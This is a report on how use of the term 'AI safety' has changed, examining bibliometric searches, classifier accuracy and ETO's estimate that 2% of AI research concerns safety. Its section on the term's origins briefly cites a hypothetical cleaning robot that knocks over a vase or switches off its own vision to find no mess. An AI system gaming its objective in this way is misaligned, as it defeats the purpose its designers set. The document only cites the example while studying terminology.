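# Measuring how the use of the term "AI safety" has changed: evidence from publications, news and search data

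## What would it mean to measure a change in how "AI safety" is used?

"AI safety" refers to a field of research and policy that tries to prevent artificial intelligence (AI) systems from causing harm. The term has no agreed definition, but people use it in two main senses. In the narrow sense, it means preventing catastrophic harm from highly capable AI, such as humans losing control of a system or a system helping someone build a weapon of mass destruction. An example is testing whether a chatbot will give a novice usable instructions for making a dangerous pathogen. In the broad sense, it means making any AI system do its job without harmful side effects. This includes work on robustness (steady performance on inputs unlike the training data), explainability (showing why a system gave a certain output) and often bias. A study of why a hospital's image-recognition program misreads scans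 from a new machine is AI safety work only in the broad sense.

People on several sides complain that the meaning of "AI safety" has shifted, but they disagree about the direction. Counts of papers, news articles and web searches may not settle this disagreement, because they measure different things and most of them do not measure meaning.

### Where the two senses come from

Harding and Kirk-Giannini (2025) name both senses in *What Is AI Safety?*. Under their "Safety Conception", a research project belongs to AI safety if it aims to prevent or reduce harms from the development and deployment of AI systems. This is slightly wider than the broad sense, since it also includes work on economic and environmental harms. Under the "Catastrophic Conception", the field deals only or mainly with catastrophic harms from future systems. They hold that the catastrophic sense is as old as the phrase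 itself, but their evidence for that date is thin. It consists of one undated statement by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an organisation that shaped the early field, about future systems whose incentives "catastrophically conflict" with human aims.

The broad sense owes much to *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, a 2016 research agenda. In it, Amodei, Olah and colleagues addressed "accidents", which they defined as unintended and harmful behaviour that may emerge from the poor design of real-world AI systems. Their running example was an office-cleaning robot that might knock over a vase because that is the faster route, or switch off its own vision so that it finds no mess to clean. They acknowledged the public discussion of superintelligent machines with badly chosen goals but set it aside, arguing that one can discuss accidents productively without such scenarios.

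The paper does not fit neatly into either sense of the term, though. Amodei and colleagues listed privacy and fairness as "related problems" rather than as parts of their topic, and they expected their approach to help with both short-term and long-term risks. Later writers could cite the paper in support of either sense. *Understanding and Avoiding AI Failures* (2021) states that the field of AI safety focuses on long-term risks from artificial general intelligence, and then takes its list of problems from Amodei and colleagues' paper.

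David Krueger, a founding research director of the British government's AI Safety Institute, thinks the term's ambiguity is deliberate. He writes in *“Alignment” and “Safety”, part one* that people worried about human extinction adopted "AI safety" around 2015. In his view, they wanted to make their concern respectable by broadening it to include things like stopping self-driving cars from crashing. This is one participant's recollection, but if he is right, the term already covered both concerns when most of the available data begin.

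### Two opposite complaints

The first complaint is that the term has become too broad. Albergotti (2024), in *The risks of expanding the definition of 'AI safety'*, reported that for most of the preceding decade a small group had used the phrase for largely theoretical, catastrophic risks, and that it was now coming to cover nearly every drawback of automation. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has warned about AI for more than a decade, told him that keeping AI from killing everyone and getting banks to make fair loans with it are different projects and need different names. Yudkowsky also guessed that researchers on bias were broadening the term to kill off work on preventing extinction, a claim about motive that word counts can't test. Anthony Aguirre of the Future of Life Institute, which has long focused on existential risk, more mildly asked people to name the specific concern they have. Krueger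 calls the change "dilution" and says that colleagues popularised the phrase "AI existential safety" to counter it.

Others make the opposite complaint, that a term which was always broad is being narrowed at the expense of people whom AI harms now. Alondra Nelson, who led the work on the White House Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights, told Albergotti that academic researchers and companies' trust-and-safety teams did the foundational work, under a broad definition. A year earlier, Lazar and Nelson (2023), in *AI safety on whose terms?*, observed that large AI companies were reportedly investing in AI safety while cutting the teams that dealt with harms from current systems. They called the prevailing technical agenda inadequate and asked for a sociotechnical one, which would study the people and institutions around a system as well as the system itself. Silva and Oduro (2026), in *Whose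 Safety?*, go further, arguing that AI safety has overshadowed AI ethics and moved political attention from present harms to threats that AI safety advocates call existential.

Both camps cite events around the AI safety summit that the British government held in November 2023. John Tasioulas, who directs an institute for AI ethics at Oxford, complained that the summit's declaration stretched safety to cover "pretty much all values under the sun". Nelson saw the AI Safety Institute, which Britain announced that autumn, as an attempt to narrow safety to technical problems of future systems. She contrasted it with a speech in which Kamala Harris, then the American vice president, called for attention to "the full spectrum of AI risk" (quoted in Chen, 2023, *The Siren Song of “AI Safety”*). The institute's own account of its work only partly fits Nelson's description, since it lists biased outputs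 and systemic discrimination among its concerns.

*Concept Creep in Safe Artificial Intelligence* (Fearnley and Habli, 2025) takes its baseline from safety engineering, the discipline behind standards for cars and industrial electronics. In that field, a safe system is one that poses no unacceptable risk of harm to health, property or the environment. Measured against that definition, the term has widened to include injustice, human extinction and milder harms such as damage to emotional wellbeing. The narrow sense of "AI safety", which focuses on extinction, is therefore one of the expansions.

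So the direction of the drift depends on the starting point. Someone who starts from the circles concerned with extinction in the early 2010s sees the term being diluted, while someone who starts from university research on algorithmic harm sees it narrowing. Both could be right about different bodies of text. The drift may also have reversed direction. Krueger thinks that the term widened after 2015 and has since come "full circle" to being shorthand for existential safety, although it still covers more than that. A comparison of two distant years could miss such a reversal. So far, everyone has also argued from examples. The quotations that Fearnley and Habli collect show that broad uses exist, but not how common they are or when they became common.

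### Three things a count can measure

The simplest measure is how often the phrase "AI safety" occurs in a corpus, a fixed body of text such as a news archive or a set of abstracts. This count can change for many reasons unrelated to the phrase's meaning. It rises when people talk more about AI in general, so careful studies also report the share of all documents in the same corpus and year that contain the phrase. It falls when people switch to a synonym. Krueger noted in his 2021 doctoral thesis that "AI alignment" had become more popular than "AI safety" for technical work on existential risk. Britain's AI Safety Institute has since changed its name to the AI Security Institute, so routine news stories about it no longer have to contain "AI safety".

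A second kind of count uses a fixed definition of AI safety and measures how much research meets it, whether or not the papers use the term. The hospital-scanner study might qualify without containing the phrase. The result depends on who wrote the definition. The Emerging Technology Observatory (ETO), which tracks trends in research, uses an intentionally broad one. Silva and Oduro chose a narrow one, modelled on the safety policies of the leading AI companies, and put the robustness of ordinary systems into a separate category. Counts of this kind can show a field growing or shrinking, but not a change in what the term means, because the definition stays fixed. They can still test half of the complaint about narrowing. If safety has displaced work on present harms, research on bias, privacy and similar problems should make up a smaller share of the total, whatever it is called.

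Dilution is a fall in the share of uses of "AI safety" that carry the narrow sense, whether or not their number falls. Suppose a newspaper prints the phrase in 10 articles one year, 8 of them in the narrow sense, and in 100 articles five years later, 30 of them in the narrow sense. Narrow uses have almost quadrupled, but the term has been diluted because their share has fallen from 80% to 30%. To find this out, somebody has to read the uses and sort them by meaning.

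Uses of the term are hard to sort into broad and narrow because people can define it one way and apply it another. Harding and Kirk-Giannini borrow a distinction from philosophy between the "manifest" concept, which people believe they are applying, and the "operative" concept, which actually governs how they apply the term. They argue that many researchers would accept the broad definition if asked but still treat work on bias as marginal to the field. They cite Wikipedia's article on AI safety, which defines the field as preventing "accidents, misuse, or other harmful consequences" and then adds that it is particularly concerned with existential risks. A reader who codes the article by its definition will mark it as broad, but one who codes it by its emphasis may well mark it as narrow. Many other uses, such as the bare name of a summit, can't be classified either way.

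### How sorting goes wrong

Sorting documents by hand is slow, so most studies automate at least part of it. A keyword filter keeps a document if it contains a term on a list. A classifier assigns each document to a category, and can be either a model trained on examples or a language model given written instructions. Both methods make mistakes, and a hypothetical example shows how much those mistakes matter.

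Take 1,000 abstracts on AI, of which 50 are truly about safety by some definition. A filter goes through them with these results:

| | About safety | Not about safety | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Filter keeps | 40 | 95 | 135 |
| Filter drops | 10 | 855 | 865 |
| Total | 50 | 950 | 1,000 |

The filter finds 40 of the 50 true safety papers, so its recall is 80%. It wrongly keeps 95 of the 950 other papers, a false positive rate of 10%. Even so, only 40 of the 135 papers it keeps are about safety, a precision of about 30%.

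Precision is low because safety papers are rare. Papers on other subjects outnumber them 19 to 1, so even a small share of those papers, wrongly included, can outnumber the safety papers correctly found. A false positive rate of only 2% would let in 19 wrong papers alongside the 40 right ones, for a precision of 68%.

Such errors distort trends as well as totals. If the number of true safety papers doubled to 100 in the next batch of 1,000, the same filter would keep 80 of them plus 90 wrong ones, for a total of 170, up from 135. The doubling would look like growth of 26%. The filter can also overstate growth if an unrelated topic that shares the keywords becomes popular. Recall takes more work to check than precision. Checking precision requires reading only the 135 papers the filter kept, while checking recall requires searching the 865 it rejected for the 10 safety papers it missed.

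These calculations assume that somebody knows which 50 papers are the true ones. In practice people or models have to judge, and researchers test the judgement by having two labellers go over the same documents. Plain agreement flatters them when one label is much commoner than the other. A lazy labeller who marked all 1,000 abstracts "not safety" would agree with a perfect one 95% of the time. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

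kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Chance agreement is how often two labellers would agree if each assigned labels at random in their own overall proportions. For the lazy labeller it is 95%, which equals the observed agreement, so kappa is 0. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement. If we treat the filter in the table as one labeller and a perfect reader as the other, they agree on 895 abstracts, or 89.5%. Chance agreement is about 82.9%, so kappa is only 0.39.

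Silva and Oduro saw the same effect in real data. They had two language models judge whether safety or ethics was a real goal of each paper or a side note. The models agreed on 85% of papers, but because 77% of the papers passed the test, kappa was 0.46, which is moderate by the usual convention. A related statistic that is less affected by lopsided labels gave 0.79. Silva and Oduro acknowledge that their check cannot catch papers that both models misjudge.

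Both models also worked from the same written definition, so even a perfect kappa would not show whether that definition was the right one. In the invented example, suppose that the 50 true papers are those that meet the narrow definition, and that 60 of the 95 wrongly kept papers deal with robustness or bias. Under the broad definition, those 60 count as correct hits, and the same filter's precision rises from 30% to 74%.

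## What does searching publication databases for the phrase find?

The easiest way to measure research on AI safety is to search a publication database, an index of the titles, abstracts and keywords of millions of papers. This is the standard method of bibliometrics, the study of research by counting and linking publications, authors and citations. Three bibliometric studies cover AI safety as a whole, and all three found fast growth. But only one searched for the phrase "AI safety" alone, and another did not require the phrase at all, so the studies measured the growth of different sets of papers.

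### How a search works

The researcher first picks a database. Scopus and Web of Science mostly index peer-reviewed journals and conference proceedings. Google Scholar also covers preprints, which authors post online without waiting for peer review, but its quality is more uneven. The researcher then writes a search string, a set of terms joined by AND and OR, and decides whether to search only titles, abstracts and keywords or the whole text. Because the same paper often turns up in several databases, the researcher removes duplicates, then reads abstracts and sometimes whole papers to exclude those that matched by accident. The remaining papers are then counted by year.

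For *A Systematic Literature Review about the impact of Artificial Intelligence* (2019), Nascimento, Vismari and colleagues searched seven databases for papers on self-driving vehicles that contained "safety" and a term such as "machine learning". They got 4,870 hits, including 3,999 from SpringerLink, where they could not limit the search to titles, abstracts and keywords. After they applied that limit themselves, 230 papers remained. Removing duplicates left 97, dropping book chapters, editorials and reports left 86, and a closer reading left 59.

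Even these 59 papers include many that aren't about AI safety, because "AI" and "safety" were separate search terms. Of the 59, 48 (81%) are about using AI to make driving safer, for example by detecting pedestrians, lanes or speed bumps. Only 11 treat AI as a possible threat to safety. Nascimento and colleagues wanted papers of both kinds, but a count of AI safety research that included all 59 would mostly measure progress in driving technology.

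Many studies also map the terms in the papers they find, usually with a program called VOSviewer. Each term is a point, and a line joins two terms that occur in the same abstract. The line is stronger when the terms share more abstracts, and an algorithm clusters terms that often occur together. The map gives a quick picture of the subjects in a set of papers, but it depends on which papers the search found.

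### Two counts of a growing field

The earliest of the three studies, *AI safety* (Juric, Sandic and Brcic, 2020), treated AI ethics and AI policy as parts of AI safety, alongside technical work, and used 13 search strings for different topics. The general string was "AI safety" OR "safe AI". Others covered topics such as explainability, fairness and "adversarial examples", which are inputs designed to fool a model. The researchers adjusted the strings on Scopus until about 90% of sampled results were relevant, then also ran them on Web of Science and Google Scholar.

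The data cover papers from 1985 to 2019, retrieved on 26 January 2020. Research activity rose markedly from 2015, and interpretability and explainable AI contributed most to the growth. AI ethics had been growing since 2003, while AI policy had hardly any papers before 2018. The paper doesn't give the total number of records, but it was at least 3,052, the number with the keyword "machine learning".

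It is unclear how much of this work was called "AI safety". For every topic except privacy, Juric and colleagues searched all fields of the records, which can include papers that mention a topic only in passing. The journals with the most technical papers in their set were *Expert Systems with Applications*, *IEEE Access* and *Neurocomputing*, which are general outlets for computing research. Much of the growth probably came from work on explainable machine learning that could be described without the term "AI safety". The results also cannot show what happened to the narrow sense, because the search string groups "friendly AI", "existential risk" and "superintelligence" with "machine ethics" under the heading of AI ethics.

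Azmi, Abdul Rahim and Hassan (2025), in *Global Trends and Governance Insights in AI Safety*, came much closer to counting the phrase itself. They searched titles, abstracts and keywords in Scopus for "AI safety" OR "safe AI" and found 608 records from 1995 to 20 June 2025. The oldest is "Safe AI—is this possible?", a 1995 article in an engineering journal, and the next dates from 2011. There were 2 records in 2016, 38 in 2020, 198 in 2024 and 120 in the first half of 2025.

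They report that 81.58% of the publications appeared in the last five years, from 2021 to 2025. That share alone doesn't show a sudden surge, because steady growth can produce the same figure. If a field grows by 40% every year, the latest five years eventually account for 1 − 1/1.4⁵, or about 81%, of its papers. The yearly counts are more informative, with 47 records in 2021, 45 in 2022, and then a more than fourfold increase in two years.

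The search also returned some odd papers. The 20 most cited include a review of methods for monitoring aircraft batteries and a program that generates traffic scenarios. A third presents a framework with the acronym SAFE-AI, which matches the search string by coincidence, although its subject, explainable AI, would count in the broad sense. Azmi and colleagues write that they kept only original, peer-reviewed work, yet their 608 records include 15 conference reviews, three editorials and an erratum. Searching for the exact phrase keeps out most of the driving papers, but the results still need screening.

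### Is AI safety research as broad as it looks?

The best-known of these reviews, *AI Safety for Everyone* (Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh, 2025), discusses what AI safety means as well as how the field has grown. It argues that the breadth of the research challenges the idea that the field is mainly about existential risk. It proposes treating AI safety as part of the wider tradition of technological safety, alongside fields such as aviation safety, while keeping existential risk as one legitimate topic.

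They searched Web of Science and Scopus, finishing on 1 November 2023. A paper had to match three groups of terms:

- a term for AI, such as "artificial intelligence", "AGI" or "reinforcement learning";
- a word beginning with "safe", "robust" or "align";
- a word for some stage in a system's life, such as "design", "model", "data", "train" or "delete".

Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh's search did not require the phrase "AI safety." It returned 2,666 distinct papers, and they added 117 more by following citations outward from 11 influential papers, a method called snowball sampling. They then excluded papers that were not mainly about AI, did not include a clear need for safe AI in their stated motivation, or were too tied to one application to offer wider lessons, which left 383.

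The number of publications in this set grew from 2016. Safe reinforcement learning was prominent and formed one of four clusters on the term map. This work tries to keep systems that learn by trial and error from doing damage as they learn. The other clusters covered supervised learning (training on labelled examples), adversarial attacks, and human and social concerns such as trust and accountability. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh also sorted the papers into eight groups by the risk they addressed. The largest group was "noise and outliers", meaning faulty or unusual data, and the smallest was "undesirable behavior", which includes the papers that directly discuss existential risk. Kasirzadeh (2025) summarizes this result in *From Doomsday to Due Diligence*, saying that only a very small fraction of the papers dealt explicitly with extinction.

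The search string helped to produce this ranking. In statistics and machine learning, "robust" is a common word for methods that cope with bad data. The examples given under noise and outliers include a classification method that trims outliers and mislabelled data, and a prediction method, from the *Journal of Process Control*, that resists outliers. Both papers have "robust" in their titles. A search that counts this word as a match will find many such papers, whether or not their authors would say they work on AI safety.

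Screening was strict. It removed about 86% of the candidates, which should have included the papers that had nothing to do with safety. The rule on motivation is a reasonable test of the broad sense, but Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh still had to judge what counts as a need for safe AI, and they report no measure of agreement between labellers. The rule against narrow applications made the field look less broad than it is. It would probably have excluded the study of hospital scans described earlier.

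The printed search string should match far more than 2,666 papers. *Scientific Discovery in the Age of AI and Supercomputing* (2025) reports 772,250 publications in Scopus since 2000 that mention "machine learning" in the title, abstract or author keywords. The word "robust" is common in that literature, and almost any paper contains a word like "model" or "data". The search probably had a further limit that the methods section does not mention. Without knowing that limit, nobody can repeat the search or tell which kinds of paper it left out.

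The choice of databases also affects what a search finds. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh acknowledge that they left out most preprints, much of the output of AI companies, and the discussions on LessWrong and the AI Alignment Forum, two online forums central to parts of the field. Much AI safety work in the narrow sense appears in these places. Juric and colleagues had already noted that the Machine Intelligence Research Institute had decided not to publish most of its research.

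A follow-up, *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides*, shows how much the choice of papers can affect the results. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh (2026) kept the 383 papers and added 1,397 from 35 research organisations and from individual researchers, up to July 2025. The organisations included Anthropic, OpenAI and Redwood Research, but also general laboratories such as Google Research and Mila. The largest group changed from noise and outliers to "system misspecification and misidentification", which covers poor design choices and unreliable tests of what a system can do. They also compared the papers with 1,770 from two AI ethics conferences and found that words about catastrophic risk were distinctive of the safety papers. They described safety research as mainly "anticipatory", concerned with risks from what AI systems may become able to do.

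The new sources may not explain the whole difference, because the second study also covers later years and uses a revised list of risks. But the second study shows that the first review's ranking of risks is not a stable feature of the field. The wide range of risks studied is a more stable finding. Papers on changing data and on unsafe exploration by learning systems remained common in the larger set, and catastrophic uses such as weapons development made up only part of one group.

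The phrase search by Azmi and colleagues offers some independent support, since it did not include papers just because they contained "robust". Their keyword map closely links "existential risk" with "superintelligence" and "value alignment", but it also includes robustness, adversarial attacks, and a cluster around ethics, governance and responsible AI. Judging by their titles, only four of the 20 most cited papers are plainly about superintelligence, artificial general intelligence or threats to human existence. Highly cited papers may not be typical, but these results suggest that researchers do not use the phrase only in the narrow sense.

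*AI Safety for Everyone* supports the claim that a large body of peer-reviewed research addresses safety in the broad sense, but it does not establish what proportion of the field addresses safety in the narrow sense. Explicit mentions of extinction are a poor measure of that proportion, because the narrow sense also covers loss of control. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh grouped work on systems that pursue goals their designers did not intend under "lack of control enforcement", separately from the extinction papers. The review also cannot show how the use of "AI safety" has changed, because its search did not require the phrase.

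### What the phrase misses

Searching for the exact phrase can also miss relevant papers. A paper on value alignment, or on the older idea of "friendly AI", may address the central concern of the narrow sense without containing "AI safety" or "safe AI", so Azmi and colleagues' search cannot find it. Juric and colleagues tried to find such papers with separate search strings, but some were restrictive. Their value alignment search also required the words "artificial" and "ethics", which a purely technical paper might not contain.

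A search can also miss papers because of where they appeared. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* has the phrase in its title, and Azmi and colleagues cite it. But it is a preprint, and it is absent from their list of the most cited papers, where the top paper has 104 citations.

If researchers concerned with extinction are switching to "alignment", as Krueger observed, a phrase search will miss more and more of their papers. The remaining uses of "AI safety" will look broader even if nobody's research has changed. This would still be dilution of the term, but it would not mean that research on extinction risk had declined.

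Adding search terms can find more of the missing papers, but each added term also reflects a view of what counts as safety. *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (2026), a review of 210 tests of AI systems, searched for "safety" or "alignment" but also for "fairness", "bias", "privacy" and "ethics". Its definition of safety covers any effort to reduce harm from AI, so its search assumed the broad sense from the start. *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* (Roytburg and Miller, 2025) adds a second filter, using 216 keywords and a language model, while ETO replaces the search string with a trained classifier.

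### Why growth needs a denominator

Hits also rise when AI research as a whole grows, and it has grown fast. NeurIPS, one of the largest machine learning conferences, accepted 1,898 papers in 2020 and 5,286 in 2025, according to Silva and Oduro. If safety papers had made up the same share of the conference in both years, their number would still have almost tripled.

The effect becomes visible when Azmi and colleagues' yearly counts stand next to the size of NeurIPS:

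| Year | Scopus records with "AI safety" or "safe AI" | Papers accepted at NeurIPS | Scopus records per 1,000 NeurIPS papers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | 38 | 1,898 | 20 |
| 2021 | 47 | 2,334 | 20 |
| 2022 | 45 | 2,671 | 17 |
| 2023 | 86 | 3,218 | 27 |
| 2024 | 198 | 4,034 | 49 |

Between 2020 and 2022, the number of records matching the phrase rose by 18%, more slowly than NeurIPS, which grew by 41%. Over the next two years, the number of records more than quadrupled, while NeurIPS grew by about half. General growth in AI research could explain the first rise but could hardly explain the second.

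The last column is a rough index, not a share, because only 17 of the 608 records come from the NeurIPS proceedings. A true share would divide each year's hits by the number of AI papers in Scopus that year. *Scientific Discovery in the Age of AI and Supercomputing* used 203 keywords to count 5,193,154 AI-related publications from 2000 to March 2025. Azmi and colleagues' records amount to about one for every 8,500 of these publications. But this total also comes from a keyword search, and "image processing" is one of its largest contributors, with 579,306 publications. A researcher who did not count all image processing as AI would get a smaller total and therefore a larger share for safety.

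## How was the figure of 2% of AI research produced?

Journalists and researchers often cite an estimate that 2% of AI research concerns safety. ETO, a project of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), published the estimate in April 2024. It used one trained classifier to identify AI articles and another to identify the safety articles among them. The estimate is rough and uses a broad definition of safety. Its accuracy depends heavily on how often the second classifier mistakes other AI articles for safety research.

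### An earlier estimate of less than 1%

In an earlier CSET study, *Exploring Clusters of Research in Three Areas of AI Safety*, Toner and Acharya (2022) used a different method, a map that groups scientific papers into clusters by which ones cite each other. This method can find papers that use different words for the same subject, which a keyword search would miss. They looked for technical work on robustness, interpretability (understanding what happens inside a model) and reward learning (letting a system infer its goal from people).

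They took keywords from three overviews of the field, leaving out terms such as "distributional shift" that are common throughout machine learning. They found 42 clusters in which at least 5% of the papers contained a keyword and at least half were about AI. After reading 20 to 30 titles from each cluster, they kept 13. They then read a random sample of titles and abstracts from each of these and dropped those in which less than 40% of the papers seemed relevant.

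This left eight clusters with 15,197 papers. Together, the clusters consisting mostly of AI papers held over 1.9 million, so the share was about 0.8%, which Toner and Acharya reported as "less than 1 percent". They acknowledged that the eight clusters contained some irrelevant papers and that other clusters probably contained relevant ones. They also doubted whether reward learning fitted well, because much of that work aimed to make robots respond better to individual users.

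Their total leaves out a cluster of 1,268 papers on superintelligence, AI risk and related subjects, including *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* and Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence*. The narrow sense of "AI safety" was most visible in this cluster. They described it in an appendix because it was not mainly technical work in one of the three areas. Including it would have raised the share only to about 0.9%.

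### What ETO counts as safety

ETO wrote its own definition of AI safety for the Research Almanac, an online dashboard of research trends that it launched in May 2023. ETO counts research whose main subject is how to make AI systems do their intended job in real-world use "with minimal adverse side effects". If a system's makers have not stated their intentions, ETO assumes that they did not intend anything a reasonable person would condemn. A credit-scoring program that illegally discriminates by race therefore fails to do its intended job, so research on preventing this counts as AI safety research.

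The definition normally includes:

- robustness, explainability and testing under real conditions;
- alignment with human values, and ways of specifying a system's goals;
- unwanted bias, and methods for making a system follow a particular idea of fairness;
- monitoring and control of AI systems;
- training for users and developers, and systems that work alongside people.

It normally excludes philosophical argument about what fairness is, most privacy-preserving machine learning, and studies of the research field. It also excludes the use of AI against problems that would exist without AI, such as crime. This rule would probably remove most of the self-driving papers that Nascimento and colleagues found, because those papers use AI to make driving safer.

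Policy research is less likely to qualify, because ETO sees it as shaping other people's incentives rather than working directly on making systems safe. Research agendas do not normally qualify either. Taken literally, that rule excludes *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, one of the best-known papers in the field.

ETO restricts the type of paper that can count more than its subject. Any side effect a paper studies must follow directly from what a deployed system does, so a paper on how widespread AI might destabilise governments does not count. Papers that mainly reframe a problem are unlikely to count, and annotators exclude unclear cases. These rules probably exclude much of the conceptual and political writing about catastrophic risk, but technical work on alignment and control still counts.

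### How the classifier learned the definition

ETO could not have people read every AI article, so it trained a program to imitate people applying the definition. According to ETO's *Documentation* for its Merged Academic Corpus, staff read the titles and abstracts of 2,806 potentially relevant articles and marked whether each was relevant to AI safety. They had picked these articles partly by drawing on safety-related conferences and workshops.

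To get more training material, ETO used weak supervision, a technique that replaces much of the hand labelling with simple rules. Each rule, called a labelling function, labels an article as about safety or not, or gives it no label. One rule might apply the label "safety" whenever an abstract contains "adversarial example". Such a rule will sometimes be wrong, but many rules combined can label thousands of articles that nobody has read.

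ETO used 83 labelling functions. Of these, 69 matched words, text patterns or publication dates, and the other 14 used clusters of articles with similar wording. ETO tested candidate rules on some of the annotated articles and selected those with a precision of at least 74%. It then worked in three steps:

1. It applied the rules to the annotated articles and to 15,000 unlabelled AI articles. Software combined the votes on each article into a single "weak" label, so called because it may be wrong.
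2. It trained a classifier on the weak labels, using logistic regression, a statistical method that estimates the probability that an article belongs to a category.
3. It ran the classifier on all the English-language AI articles in its corpus, which covers more than 280 million scholarly articles on all subjects. An article counts as English-language if it has an English title or abstract.

A separate classifier identifies which articles are about AI. ETO trained it on papers from arXiv, a preprint server where authors tag their papers by subject. ETO counts an article as AI safety research only if it passes both classifiers.

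ETO mentions publication year as one clue its rules used to tell safety work from unrelated work. If a rule made recent papers more likely to get the safety label, it could account for some of the measured growth. ETO does not say how many of the 69 rules used dates or how much influence they had.

The classifier also dates from 2023, and the corpus's change log lists no retraining since then. New terms have entered safety research as chatbots have spread, so the classifier may miss a larger share of recent safety papers than of older ones. This would make the growth in safety research look slower than it was.

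### How accurate is the count?

ETO tested the classifier on annotated articles it had not used for training. Precision was 73.1%, so about one in four articles that the classifier labelled as safety did not meet the definition, according to ETO's staff. Recall was 79.8%, so the classifier missed about one in five safety articles.

Other CSET researchers independently annotated 256 of the articles and agreed with those judgements on 75% of them. ETO does not report Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, but its test scores imply that about 30% of the test articles were about safety. If the 256 articles had a similar mix, the annotations would have agreed on 58% of them by chance, and kappa would be only about 0.4.

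The measured precision may not hold for the full corpus, where safety articles are much rarer than in the test set. ETO's scores imply a false positive rate of about 13% on the test articles. The rate across all AI articles must be far lower, because the classifier labelled only about 2.5% of them as safety. This is plausible, since a typical AI article is easier to rule out than the ones ETO chose for annotation. But ETO does not report that rate, and small differences in it would change the precision considerably.

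The first edition of the count found about 30,000 safety articles among 1.2 million AI articles. If recall was 80% in the full corpus too, the true number depends on the false positive rate. At a rate of 0.5%, missed articles and false positives would roughly cancel out, and the true number would be about 30,000. At 1% it would be about 23,000, and at 2% about 8,000, or 0.6% of AI research.

Outside researchers could narrow this range by reading a few hundred randomly chosen papers with the safety label to estimate precision directly. ETO publishes its labels for individual papers in OpenAlex, an open index of research, and explains them in the ETO *Documentation* for that dataset.

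### Three editions of the count

ETO has released three versions, each covering six calendar years. The first is *The state of global AI safety research* (2024) and the second is *Still a drop in the bucket* (2025). *Announcing Updates to the Research Almanac* (2026) introduced the third, which ETO presents as a table by country.

| | 2024 edition | 2025 edition | 2026 edition |
|---|---|---|---|
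| Years covered | 2017–2022 | 2018–2023 | 2019–2024 |
| Safety articles | about 30,000 | about 45,000 | about 56,000 (calculated) |
| Growth from first to last year | 315% | 312% | United States 66%, China 365%, India 1,481% |
| Share of AI research | 2% | about 2% | about 3% (calculated) |
| Articles with American authors | 40% | 30% | 21% |
| Articles with Chinese authors | 12% | 12% | 12% |

The 11,829 American articles make up 21% of the total for 2026, which implies about 56,000 safety articles overall. Their share of AI research is a rougher estimate, based on ETO's statement that nearly 200,000 articles on AI in medicine make up roughly 10% of AI research. That implies about 2 million AI articles, of which the safety articles would be about 2.8%.

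India produced almost 16 times as many safety articles in 2024 as in 2019, but from a very small base. Its total for the six years was 2,327, about a fifth of the American total.

Much of the table's apparent fall in the American share of safety research, by almost half in two years, probably comes from changes in the counting. Multiplying the totals by the shares gives about 12,000 American articles in the first edition and 13,500 in the second, compared with 11,829 in the third. The third edition replaced 2018 with 2024, which should have raised the American total, because American output grew by 66% between 2019 and 2024. Since the total fell instead, ETO must have counted fewer American articles for some of the years that the second and third editions both cover.

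ETO changed several things that could explain this. The 2026 edition uses what ETO calls more accurate data on authors' affiliations. The corpus has also lost Web of Science as a source. *Identifying Emerging Technologies in Research* (Aiken, Dunham and colleagues, 2024) lists it as one of six databases behind the corpus, but it is not among the five on the current list.

Missing data can also lower a country's share. The ETO *Documentation* for the Research Almanac explains that an article without information on its authors' organisations still counts towards the world total but may not count towards any country. Chinese output grew so fast that it could have hidden a similar loss, so the steady Chinese share of 12% doesn't rule out this problem.

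The growth rates are also hard to compare. ETO warns that data for the most recent two years may be materially incomplete, because its sources take time to add new publications. Each edition's growth rate is measured up to the last year the edition covers, so it depends partly on how complete that year's data were when ETO ran the count.

### How the count can quadruple while the share stays at 2%

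ETO explains the steady 2% by noting that AI research as a whole is also growing, but safety research grew much faster. ETO's *The state of global AI research* reports that AI research grew by 121% between 2017 and 2022, to 2.21 times its starting size. Safety research grew by 315% over the same years, to 4.15 times. Safety's share of each year's articles therefore rose about 1.9-fold (4.15 divided by 2.21), for example from 1.5% to 2.8%.

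The published 2% doesn't show this rise because it pools six years into one number. Consecutive editions also share five of their six years, so even a steep rise in the yearly share changes the pooled figure slowly. Counting each year separately can show the change more clearly. For example, Silva and Oduro found that safety's share of conference papers rose from 0.5% in 2020 to 6.4% in 2025.

Rounding also hides some of the change. In the first edition, the share was 30,000 articles out of 1.2 million, or about 2.5%, which ETO reported as 2%. ETO could find a noticeably different share in a later edition and still report 2%.

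The total for AI research also seems to have changed between editions. The 45,000 safety articles made up less than 2.5% of AI research in 2018–2023, so there must have been more than 1.8 million AI articles. That is at least 600,000 more than in the first edition, which covered five of the same six years. One more year could hardly have added that many. A more likely explanation is that ETO recounted AI research between editions, since Aiken and colleagues report that CSET had updated its AI classifier. The safety count may also have changed, because it includes only articles that the classifier identifies as AI research.

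The two published figures of 2% are weak evidence that safety's share of AI research stayed the same. The share rose within the first edition, where ETO counted both AI and safety articles in the same way.

### How the figure travelled

ETO shared its results exclusively with Semafor, which made the figure public in *Despite the AI safety hype, a new study finds little research* (2024). Semafor reported that the researchers had used a broader definition that was not restricted to existential risks. It did not list the topics that counted, and described a safety article only as one that "subject matter experts would consider highly relevant to the topic".

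Semafor also reported that 5% of the 172,621 AI papers by American authors from 2017 to 2021 were about safety, compared with 1% for China. This is consistent with the 2% figure because the 5% is a share of American papers only. It also fits ETO's other numbers for 2017–2022. Americans contributed to 40% of the 30,000 safety articles and 18% of the 1.2 million AI articles, which gives 12,000 out of 216,000, or 5.6%. The same calculation for China gives 1.2%. But the American figure depends on a count of American safety articles that ETO later appears to have revised.

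The article noted that CSET might have an interest in the result, having received over $100 million from Open Philanthropy. Semafor described Dustin Moskovitz, who backs Open Philanthropy, as a major advocate of AI safety. Such a funder might welcome a low figure because it supports the case for more safety research. However, ETO's definition includes explainability, bias and ordinary robustness, which makes the share larger and so weakens that suspicion.

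Two days later, DailyAI's *Just 2% of AI research is looking at safety* (2024) repeated the finding. The article gave the figure as 2%, but its summary changed this to "less than 2%", which was wrong because the unrounded number was above 2%.

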